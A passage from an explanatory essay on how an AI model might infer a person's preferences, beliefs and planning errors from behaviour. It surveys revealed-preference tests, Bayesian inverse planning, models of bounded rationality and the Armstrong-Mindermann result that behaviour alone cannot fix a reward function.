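| Week 2 | $5 | $10 | 2 noodles, 4 dumplings | $50 | $40 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and had $10 left for more food. She chose the first basket, so it must have had a higher utility for her. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and had $10 left, but she chose the second, so the second must have had the higher utility. No single utility function can rank each basket above the other.

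The general rule covers longer chains of purchases. Let p_t be the list of prices on occasion t and x_t the quantities bought, so the total cost is p_t · x_t. The basket x_t is "revealed preferred" to x_s if x_s would have cost no more on occasion t (p_t · x_s ≤ p_t · x_t), and strictly revealed preferred if x_s would have cost less. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any cycle in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Maya's two baskets form the shortest possible cycle.

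It is easy to see that anyone who maximises a fixed utility function, and prefers more to less, will satisfy GARP. The surprising part of Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967, is the converse. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set it out, these statements about a finite set of purchases are equivalent:

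1. Some preference ranking explains all the purchases, and under it a small change to any basket can always improve it.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t such that u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) for every pair of occasions s and t.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all the purchases.

In the third statement, u_t is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λ_t is the value of an extra dollar at that time. A computer can check quickly whether such numbers exist. For Maya, the inequalities require u₂ ≤ u₁ − 10λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 10λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −10(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

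When the numbers exist, they give a utility function that fits the data, though never the only one. Because the first statement implies the fourth, Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that a finite number of purchases can never show that someone's utility function is not concave. "Concave" means roughly that a further helping adds no more utility than the one before. The test therefore rejects very little, but when it does reject, the cause cannot be a badly chosen formula for the utility function.

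### Finding the date of a change

If one utility function cannot explain Maya's purchases, perhaps two can, one before some date and one after it. Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, allow a single change of a simple kind:

u(x) = v(x) before time τ, and u(x) = v(x) + α · x from time τ onwards

The base utility v can take any increasing, concave form. The list α gives each good an extra value per unit after the change. Aprem and Krishnamurthy require these extra values to be positive, so if Maya came to like noodles less, the model would have to represent this as a greater liking for other goods.

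They prove that a set of purchases fits this model if numbers exist that satisfy a modified version of Afriat's inequalities:

- for purchases before τ, v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t), exactly as before
- for purchases from τ onwards, v_s ≤ v_t + λ_t p_t · (x_s − x_t) − α · (x_s − x_t)
- for each good i from τ onwards, α_i ≤ λ_t p_t,i, where p_t,i is the price of that good

The last condition ensures that v itself increases with every good. The assistant tries each possible date and keeps those for which a solution exists. For Maya's two weeks, a solution exists if her preferences changed in week 2. For example, with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 2, an extra value of 16 for each plate of dumplings and 1 for each bowl of noodles satisfies every inequality. Many other values also work, so Aprem and Krishnamurthy choose the smallest change that fits.

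When the data contain measurement errors, the inequalities may not hold exactly for any possible date of the change. Researchers then calculate the smallest allowance that would make the inequalities hold for each date, and choose the date that needs the least. A further test compares this allowance with the amounts that noise alone would produce. If the allowance is too large, even a model with one change does not fit the data.

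In 1,000 simulations with two goods and a change of preferences at time 26, they compared their method with a CUSUM detector that knew the utility functions before and after the change. They describe their method's performance as comparable, given how much less it assumes.

Aprem and Krishnamurthy's real-data example comes from the Tech Buzz Game, a fantasy stock market that Yahoo! and O'Reilly Media ran in 2005. Players traded shares in technologies, guided by how many people were searching for each one. Aprem and Krishnamurthy used data on two wireless technologies, Wi-Fi and WiMAX, from 1 to 29 April. They treated the search figures as prices and the share prices as quantities bought. The full data violated GARP, but the data up to 17 April satisfied it. The modified inequalities had a solution with a change of preferences on 18 April, just after Intel announced a WiMAX chip. The smallest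 change that fitted the data gave WiMAX an extra value of 5.9 and Wi-Fi none.

The date and direction of the detected change make sense, but this is one event in one month of data, and the substitutes for prices and quantities are loose. It is also doubtful that anyone's preferences changed. Players who heard about the chip would expect more people to search for WiMAX, and would pay more for its shares even if they wanted the same things as before. The method detects a change in the utility function that best describes behaviour, which a change in beliefs can also cause.

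### Mistakes, and changes that leave no trace

Maya may also have violated GARP because she misread a price, bought dumplings for a guest, or chose carelessly. Dziewulski and colleagues note that violations are very common in real purchase data, partly because a single small error can cause one.

Economists therefore measure how serious a violation is. Under Afriat's measure, the critical cost-efficiency index, one basket counts as preferred to another only if the rejected basket would have cost at most a fraction e of the money spent. The index is the highest e at which the violations disappear. In each of Maya's weeks, the rejected basket would have cost 80% of what she spent, so her index is 0.8. To explain her purchases with one utility function, the assistant must assume she was willing to waste a fifth of her money. If the rejected baskets had cost $49, the index would be 0.98, and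 a slip would be a much more plausible explanation.

The timing of the violations gives another clue. If preferences changed once and stayed changed, the purchases before the change should be consistent with each other, and so should the purchases after it. Careless choices should produce contradictions within each period too. Neither clue is conclusive, because people sometimes make large mistakes, and sometimes several in the same week.

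Consistent purchases do not show that preferences stayed the same. Suppose noodles cost $10 and dumplings $5 every week. Maya spends her $50 on 5 bowls of noodles one week and on 10 plates of dumplings the next. Her taste may have reversed completely, but both baskets cost $50, so neither is strictly revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. A utility function that gives both baskets the same value explains both choices. A price rise can also mask a change in taste. If noodles become more expensive just as Maya tires of them, she buys fewer, as someone with constant tastes might.

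The test can detect a change in preferences only if prices vary in a way that makes choices under the old and new preferences contradict each other. Maya's prices happened to do this when they swapped, but an assistant may have to wait years for her noodle shop to change its prices.

### Asking the same question again

Researchers can avoid the wait by asking people the same question several times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this with a hard moral choice between two hypothetical patients who both need the only available kidney. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had already studied repeated choices of this kind, but with fewer than 50 participants in each study.

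The larger study described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, life years to be gained, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 choices between pairs of patients in each session and could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so someone who completed all five sessions saw each of these pairs ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients to make the repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of these completed all five.

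Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of instability. One, response instability, is how often a person departs from their own more common answer to a repeated pair. Its average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. It was lowest for the two pairs in which seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. It was higher for people who took more features into account, and slightly higher for those who thought for longer.

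Keswani and colleagues argue that these patterns show that the instability is more than random noise. But noisily rational choice predicts the main pattern, that people change their answers more often when the decision is close, without any change of preference. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, someone with fixed preferences will choose the patient they value less 6% of the time if the difference in value is about 2.75, and 20% if it is about 1.4. A changed answer to a close decision is therefore weak evidence that the person's preferences have changed.

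Model instability is meant to capture a change in how a person decides. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 choices. They compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. The longer the time between two sessions, the less their models agreed. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but unlikely to be due to chance.

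Sixty choices are not many for estimating the weights of eight features, so two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if the person's preferences had not changed, and they would differ more if the person's answers were noisy. This probably explains part of the strong correlation (0.65) between stable responses and stable models. The weak correlation with time is better evidence of real change, because estimation error alone should not grow with the gap between sessions.

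The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups, and suggested three mechanisms to explain them:

| Responses | Model | People | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Growing reliance on the most important feature, from a simple start |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Growing reliance on the most important feature, from a more complex start |
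| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Little change in a complex way of deciding, which makes answers vary |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large shifts in the importance of different features, or more random answers |

The evidence for the last mechanism is weaker than it looks. In the group with unstable responses and models, the measure of shifting importance rose steeply from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But this measure adds up all changes since the first session, so it can never fall and would rise even if the answers were random. People in this group also answered faster than those with unstable responses and stable models, which suggests they thought less about each case.

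Instability made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on each person's choices. One kind used the two-option form of the Boltzmann rule, and its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on everyone's choices together. Its gap was 5 points, but it made errors more often than the first network in every group.

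That gap does not show that preferences changed, since random answers are hard to predict at any time. But among people who were unstable on both measures, the network that used the Boltzmann rule made more errors the further the test session was from the training session. This trend was significant after training on the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significance after training on the second (p = 0.06). If people's answers were equally random throughout, the model should do no worse a week later, so something about their choices was probably changing.

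### Reflection or fatigue

The people with stable responses relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that after considering dozens of patients, the participants may have worked out what mattered most to them, so their later answers express a better-formed preference. Psychologists call forming preferences while choosing "preference construction". The second is that the participants may have grown tired of comparing eight features and saved effort by looking at one or two.

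If people were reflecting, an AI system that allocates kidneys should follow their later answers. If they were tired, it should follow the earlier ones, which they gave while still considering all the information. Yet in both cases people would make the same choices, using fewer features and giving more weight to the most important one. More sessions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because practice and boredom would both increase.

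A person may answer faster because they have made up their mind or because they have stopped paying attention, and response times don't show which. The researchers asked those who completed all five sessions to describe their strategy, but only once, at the end, so the descriptions cannot show how or why it had changed. The people with stable responses also rated more features as important than they appeared to use in their choices. They may have considered the extra features and found them less important, or stopped reading them.

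The same difficulty arises for people whose answers stayed unstable. They may not have formed a preference yet, in which case an AI system should wait for one, or they may believe that each case deserves a fresh and complicated judgement. Keswani and colleagues conclude that even long-term records of choices don't contain enough information to tell why a particular person changed, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

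## Assigning blame among preferences, beliefs and plans

When its model of Maya starts to fail, the assistant needs to know which part to repair. It can't observe her preferences, beliefs or plans, but it can calculate how probable each combination of them is, given what she did. With θ for her preferences, b for her beliefs and m for her planner, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ, b, m | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ, b, m) × P(θ, b, m)

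The last term is the prior probability of the combination. The assistant finds the likelihood, P(actions | θ, b, m), by giving the planner those preferences and beliefs and calculating how often the planner would produce the observed actions. Cognitive scientists call this method Bayesian inverse planning.

The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to each combination, such as loving noodles and thinking the shop is closed. Estimating each part separately would miss how a change in one can offset a change in another. If Maya walks past the shop, that is evidence against her loving noodles and knowing the shop is open, but not against her loving noodles and thinking it is closed.

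### Two evenings at the noodle shop

Suppose the assistant considers four explanations for Tuesday's walk home. Perhaps nothing has changed, and this was the one evening in ten when Maya doesn't stop. Perhaps her tastes have changed, and she now stops on only 10% of evenings. She may think the shop has closed. Or she may have planned badly just this once, for example by leaving work too late for last orders.

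| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of walking past | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.31 |
| New taste | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.17 |
| Thinks the shop is closed | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| One-off slip in planning | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.15 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.26, gives the posterior. A false belief is now the most probable explanation, but at 0.37 it is still more likely to be wrong than right. Walking past is least likely if nothing changed, but that explanation still has a probability of 0.31 because its prior was so much higher than the others.

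On Wednesday, the assistant messages Maya that the shop is open until ten. If she thought it was closed, the message corrects that belief, and if she slipped on Tuesday, the slip does not affect what she does now. She is still likely to walk past only if her tastes have changed. The likelihood is 0.90 under that explanation and 0.10 under each of the others.

Maya walks past again, and the probability of a new taste rises to 0.65. The table compares this with two other ways Wednesday could have gone.

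| Explanation | After Tuesday | Message, walks past | No message, walks past | Message, stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| New taste | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Thought the shop was closed | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Slipped on Tuesday | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Without the message, Maya's second walk past the shop would have raised the probability of a false belief to 0.63 rather than shifting the blame to her tastes, because someone who thinks a shop is closed keeps walking past it. After the message, a false belief no longer made a walk past likely. A walk past was now nine times as likely under a new taste as under any other explanation, so the odds of a new taste rose ninefold, from about 0.21 to 1.88. If she had stopped, the odds would have fallen by a factor of nine.

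The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If Maya is equally likely to have read the message or not, the probability of a new taste rises only to 0.40, and a false belief is still the most likely explanation at 0.49. If the prior for a new taste is 0.01 instead of 0.05, with the difference added to "nothing changed", the probability of a new taste reaches only 0.27 after two walks past and a message that she certainly read.

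This example simply assumes its likelihoods. A working system has to calculate them from a model of what people believe and how they plan.

### Inferring false beliefs

In 2016, methods for learning preferences usually treated any departure from the best choice as random noise. Evans and colleagues instead inferred simulated walkers' beliefs, utilities, discounting and noise together. They first assumed that every value within set limits was equally probable. Their program then calculated how probable the walker's route was under each combination of values on a grid.

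Suppose the walker who goes the long way to the vegetarian café passes a noodle shop that is closed. If the walker knew the shop was closed, the walker seems to have been avoiding the doughnuts. If not, the walker may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

The joint posterior links these possibilities. If the walker was confident that the shop was open, the route is most probable when it valued noodles highly. If it thought the shop was closed, the route is equally probable however much it liked noodles, so the route is no evidence of how much it liked them. Likewise, if Maya thinks the shop is closed on Tuesday, her walking past gives the assistant no reason to change its estimate of how much she likes noodles.

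Evans and colleagues compared their program's conclusions with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open and saw two earlier walks that suggested it preferred the café. They then rated four explanations of a new route. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the walker ended up at the doughnut shop, and avoiding temptation highest when it took the long way round.

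The second experiment removed both pieces of background information. The researchers asked 31 people to explain one route and 40 to explain the other in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories. The program's three leading explanations for each route were the same as the people's. This time, false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

Temptation became a less likely explanation because it fits the route only if the utilities are finely balanced. The walker must like the café enough to set out for it, but not so much that it can resist a doughnut on the way. A false belief fits a much wider range of utilities. Bayesian inference favours an explanation that works across a wide range of values over one that needs particular values, even if both can reproduce the behaviour exactly.

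In the third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts twice and the café once. 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 0.59. A version of the program that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as noise. The result shows that many people consider more than how often someone chooses each option, but the margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that most people would conclude the walker preferred the café.

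Agreement with human judges is a limited test, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real tastes to discover. Evans and colleagues themselves called for other standards. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) also modelled human judgement in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, and added what the actor can see to the things to infer.

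In a later experiment, reported in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people directly about the beliefs of a player in a maze. The player needed keys, some hidden in boxes, to reach a gem. If a player who needs a blue key walks past box 1, the player probably believes it contains no blue key. The model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A simpler model, in which players always move physically closer to their gem, had correlations of only 0.17 and 0.04. To infer a belief from an action, an observer needs to understand how the action fits into a plan.

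The study shows that people and the model can infer beliefs from behaviour. It doesn't test whether they can recognise a false belief, because the player always knew what the boxes contained.

### Acting well on a wrong idea of the controls

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Suppose Maya thinks the walk to the noodle shop takes 5 minutes when it takes 15. She leaves work at 7.50 to make last orders at 8.00, sees that she'll be too late, and goes home. Her plan was sensible given her belief, but an observer who assumes she knows the real walking time may conclude that she never wanted noodles.

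Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a method for such cases. They assume that a person's choices are noisily rational given the person's own idea of how the world works:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here a is an action in situation s, R is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next situation, s′, and γ discounts later rewards. Standard methods average over the situations that would actually follow the action, whereas Reddy and colleagues average over those the person expects.

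Because this adds a second unknown, they first watch the person pursue known goals and find the beliefs that best explain the actions. They then use those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. A single known goal is not enough for the first step, because the method could explain any action by assuming that the person expects it to lead straight to that goal. With several goals, one set of beliefs must explain all the actions. The assistant could do something similar by watching Maya leave for trains and appointments. If she regularly sets off ten minutes late for those too, she probably underestimates walking times in general.

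In one simulation, the user steered a dot as if it had no momentum, so it kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered this mistaken belief. In another, simulated users of a grid game were confused about which control did what. A standard method failed to learn their rewards, but succeeded once it was given the beliefs estimated in the first step. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than random guessing but much worse than the two-step method.

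Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, and often crashed. For each button press, the software worked out where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the real action that would bring it closest to that point. Each person played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. They landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the help (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, but agreement with "My actions were carried out" did not change significantly.

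One would expect that contrast if the software had learned the players' intentions. But the help also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made the game easier whatever the players believed. The study didn't test whether the method can learn real people's preferences, because the researchers knew every player's goal. They tested this only on simulated users.

Other researchers have tried to infer beliefs and rewards together. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes and overestimates how often food appears. The true chances of food appearing at each step were 0.15 and 0.10, but the animal assumed 0.20 and 0.15. They used the animal's actions and observations to recover both its mistaken assumptions and how it weighed food against effort.

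*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains why such joint estimates need a good prior. A person may find an action attractive because its outcome is very rewarding or because they are too optimistic about reaching it, and either can produce the same behaviour. The paper's prior includes a setting, λ, for how accurate the person's beliefs about the world are likely to be. With a high λ, the assistant would assume that Maya is well informed and tend to attribute failed predictions to her tastes. A low λ would let it explain almost any behaviour of hers by a strange belief. Wei and colleagues say that their prior reduces the ambiguity only to some extent, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot remove it.

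### False beliefs behind requests

Assistants based on language models face the same problem when a user asks for the wrong thing. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who sees an error about a missing package and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Reinstalling the package doesn't fix the error, but an assistant that infers the programmer's false belief can switch the program to the right environment.

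Ruan and colleagues found that about 47% of instructions in a collection of real coding conversations were incomplete or incorrect for what the user was trying to do. Assistants recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

The researchers then tested six language models on 390 invented situations in which a user's request rests on a mistaken belief. When they asked GPT-5.6-Sol only for a solution, its average score was about 24. When they told it to first infer the user's beliefs and background and then use them, it scored 37, and when it also had ten turns of earlier conversation, it scored 68. Telling it to reason step by step instead raised the score only to 26. The model could often work out what the user believed, but didn't reliably use this unless told to.

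Even with ten turns, it was better at inferring the user's beliefs (69) than the user's profile of background, expertise and preferences (42). But every situation in the test contains a false belief, so a model isn't penalized for suspecting one everywhere. An assistant that questioned all of Maya's requests would do well on such a test, but she would soon find it unbearable.

*MindHelper* (2026) deals with that risk by asking when a correction is worth making. In its example, a household robot infers that a man named David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot stays silent until he looks for the apple and can't find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator. If Maya wrongly thinks the noodle shop is closed on Sundays but never walks that way on a Sunday, the assistant has no reason to mention it.

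Language models can also do some of the computation in inverse planning. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes a system that uses one to estimate the likelihoods. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the method to people's relationships and their beliefs about those relationships. A model like that could include the possibility that Maya goes to the shop to see her friend behind the counter.

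### Plans that look only a short way ahead

Someone who wants noodles and knows the shop is open can still fail to get any by not thinking far enough ahead. Suppose the shop takes only cash. Maya walks straight there without stopping at the cash machine, realises her mistake at the door, and goes home. Under the Boltzmann rule, which assumes she has already worked out where every route leads, her walk is poor evidence that she wanted noodles, but most people would consider it good evidence.

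Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a planner that can make this kind of mistake:

1. The agent draws a random limit on how many possible situations it will consider before acting.
2. It searches for a route to its goal and stops when it finds one or reaches the limit.
3. It follows the best partial plan it has found.
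4. When that plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it plans again from where it is.

During the search, the agent chooses which situation s to examine next with a probability that depends on its estimated cost:

P(examine s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

The term c(s) is the cost of reaching s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining cost of reaching goal g, and γ now sets how random the search is. The Boltzmann rule is the same, but the noise is in the agent's planning instead of its actions, so one bad decision during the search can lead to a series of deliberate but misguided steps.

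Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers an agent's goal by keeping a set of guesses, each of which combines a goal with a partial plan. When the agent moves, the method gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move, and it can replace unlikely guesses with better ones. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it needs much less computing than standard methods, which must work out the best action in every situation for every possible goal before they begin.

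Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In Taxi, a driver has to deliver a passenger. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent needs single-use keys to reach one of three gems. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and in Intrusion Detection, an agent attacks computer servers. The table shows the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through.

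| Task | Possible goals | Plan search | Standard Boltzmann method | Boltzmann method that saw the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard method did no better than chance on two tasks, mainly because its calculations were too large to finish properly. The method given the routes in advance avoided this difficulty and by this stage did better than plan search on every task. The results are therefore stronger evidence that plan search is practical than that its account of planning is right. In Doors, Keys & Gems, plan search took less than a second per step on average, against 154 seconds for the standard method. Its early guesses were also good. A quarter of the way through, they were better than those of the method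 given the routes on three of the four tasks.

The researchers generated the imperfect routes with the same planner that their method assumes, which gave the method an advantage. They therefore also tested it on routes by five people, and it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73% in Block Words.

A small comparison with human observers gives better evidence for the account of planning. Eight people watched ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure, and judged the agent's goal at regular intervals. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with plan search and 0.51 with the Boltzmann method that had seen the routes. In one case, the agent picked up a key, went some way and then turned back for another key. People and plan search switched to the gem that required both keys. The Boltzmann method still favoured the wrong gem, because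 it treats turning back as more noise.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

A follow-up paper, *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), separated three kinds of mistake. A person may pursue a muddled version of their goal, for instance by spelling "pear" as "paer". They may not plan far enough ahead, or they may carry out a good plan clumsily. The size of a detour can help distinguish the last two. Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may have made a careless movement. If they get as far as the bus stop, they probably forgot the keys when planning.

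Alanqary and colleagues added each kind of mistake to the plan-search model. They compared the full model with versions that lacked one kind of mistake, and with the ordinary Boltzmann rule. Each experiment used 16 routes, some efficient and others designed to make a particular mistake the most likely explanation. After excluding people who failed basic checks, they had 18 participants for Doors, Keys & Gems and 27 for Block Words.

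In the maze, the full model's estimates correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87. On one route, the agent wastes a key on the first of two doors, which puts the red gem out of reach. People recognised the red gem as the agent's goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the agent would never get there. The full model also identified the red gem at that point, but the Boltzmann rule's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

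In Block Words, the full model's correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people and the full model inferred that it wanted "pear". The Boltzmann rule favored "reap", because "reap" is fewer moves away from "paer" than "pear" is.

In the maze, simpler models did slightly better than the full model when the agent's only mistakes were careless movements. In Block Words, the Boltzmann rule also did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves. A brief planning error looks much like a careless movement, so the assistant will often be unable to tell the two apart.

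People were better at inferring an agent's goal despite its mistakes than at diagnosing the mistakes. When asked whether the agent had made a mistake, 81% of participants noticed one in the maze and 70% in Block Words, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. Someone can therefore infer a goal correctly without knowing what went wrong. The assistant has to identify both, because a reminder to bring cash would prevent one kind of failure but not another.

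Human judgement is also a questionable standard because people overestimate how rational other people are. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, found the same tendency in language models. They asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict people's choices in thousands of problems about gambles. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest average payoff, whereas people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. Yet when it inferred people's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. An assistant could therefore agree almost perfectly with human judges while sharing their tendency to interpret mistakes as rational choices.

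Later work has added more detail to these planners. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers both a person's goals and how much computation they put into a decision. Its models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models at inferring destinations from routes, inferring what people meant by their words, and predicting chess moves. The inferred computation also correlated with chess players' skill, which suggests that it measures something real. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had acknowledged that their method could only choose among a fixed list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) removes this limit by representing a person's intention as a short computer program, which can include intermediate goals and rules about their order.

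### When the blame falls on the wrong part

Suppose Tuesday's walk past was a slip, but the assistant records it as a new taste. It then expects Maya to stop on 10% of evenings, so over the next 20 evenings it predicts 2 stops when she would make about 18. The error also changes what the assistant suggests for lunch, for her birthday and for a holiday in Japan, because a new taste, unlike a slip, is evidence about other meals.

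The damage depends partly on whether the assistant treats the matter as settled. If it keeps all four explanations after Tuesday and sends no message, it predicts a 45% chance that she will stop on Wednesday. If she does stop, its prediction for Thursday rises to 83%. If it has instead set the probability of a new taste to 1, no later evidence can change that probability under Bayes' rule, and its prediction stays at 10%. It then has to explain each visit to the shop as noise or a new false belief, which also makes its estimates of noise and of her beliefs less accurate.

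The assistant's own actions can prolong the error further. If it concludes that Maya has tired of noodles, it may order groceries for her and suggest another way home. She then stops for noodles less often because she has food at home, and an assistant that ignores its influence on her behavior will count each walk home without a stop as more evidence that her tastes have changed.

An assistant whose hypotheses leave out the right explanation can make the same mistake without choosing to. Suppose it considers only "nothing changed", with a prior of 0.95, and "new taste", with a prior of 0.05. Two walks past raise the probability of a new taste to 0.81, compared with 0.28 if it considers all four explanations and sends no message.

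Across the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), using the wrong model of the planner did far more harm to preference inference than the planner's irrationality itself, which sometimes even made preferences easier to infer. In one of the paper's examples, a person who plans only a few steps ahead takes a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes noisily rational choice concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the larger one.

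*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. But in its experiments, with several biases and environments, the inferred rewards consistently improved as the model came closer to people's actual behaviour. Adding false beliefs and short-sighted plans to the assistant's model of Maya is therefore likely to help, even if that model is still imperfect.

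A division of blame that fits one setting may fail in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) jointly estimated language models' preferences and decision errors from their answers to direct questions, then used the estimates to predict how the same models would play several games. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. The models may have had different preferences in the games, or the estimates may have counted some of their decision errors as generosity. The assistant faces the same uncertainty if it learns about Maya from her answers to questions and then predicts what she does on the way home.

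## What behaviour alone cannot settle

To explain Tuesday's walk home, the assistant had to assume something about how Maya plans, for example that she usually stops if she loves noodles and knows the shop is open. Without any such assumptions, it could use unlimited data to predict exactly what she would do in every possible situation, but it would have no way to work out what she wants.

### Any preference fits any behaviour

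Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone does not determine their reward function. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible with π. The proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

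What Maya does in the evenings is therefore compatible with her loving noodles, hating them, or caring only about lamp posts. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, after theorems showing that no learning method outperforms the rest without making assumptions about its problem. They also compare it to David Hume's argument that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be.

Some compatible pairs are degenerate, meaning that anyone could build them mechanically from the policy without learning anything about the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give three:

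| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, so the assistant can neither help nor harm her |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wanted even her mistakes, such as arriving without cash |
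| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants |

Behaviour also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. A Maya who likes noodles and plans fairly well would behave identically to one who dislikes noodles just as much and plans for the opposite of what she wants. An assistant that believed the second explanation would try to keep her away from the shop.

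Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged, and watching an optimal agent in many environments can resolve some other ambiguities. But more observation can't resolve this one, because π already specifies what the agent does in every situation.

The ambiguity can lead the assistant to choose very badly. Regret is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy an agent follows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem showing that, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant must take Maya either to the shop or home, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. If it picks the shop when the shop is worth −1 and home is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin limits the average regret to 1, and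 no other method has a better worst case. Few people would attribute most of these reward functions to anyone, but the assistant needs an assumption to exclude them.

### Why simplicity does not help

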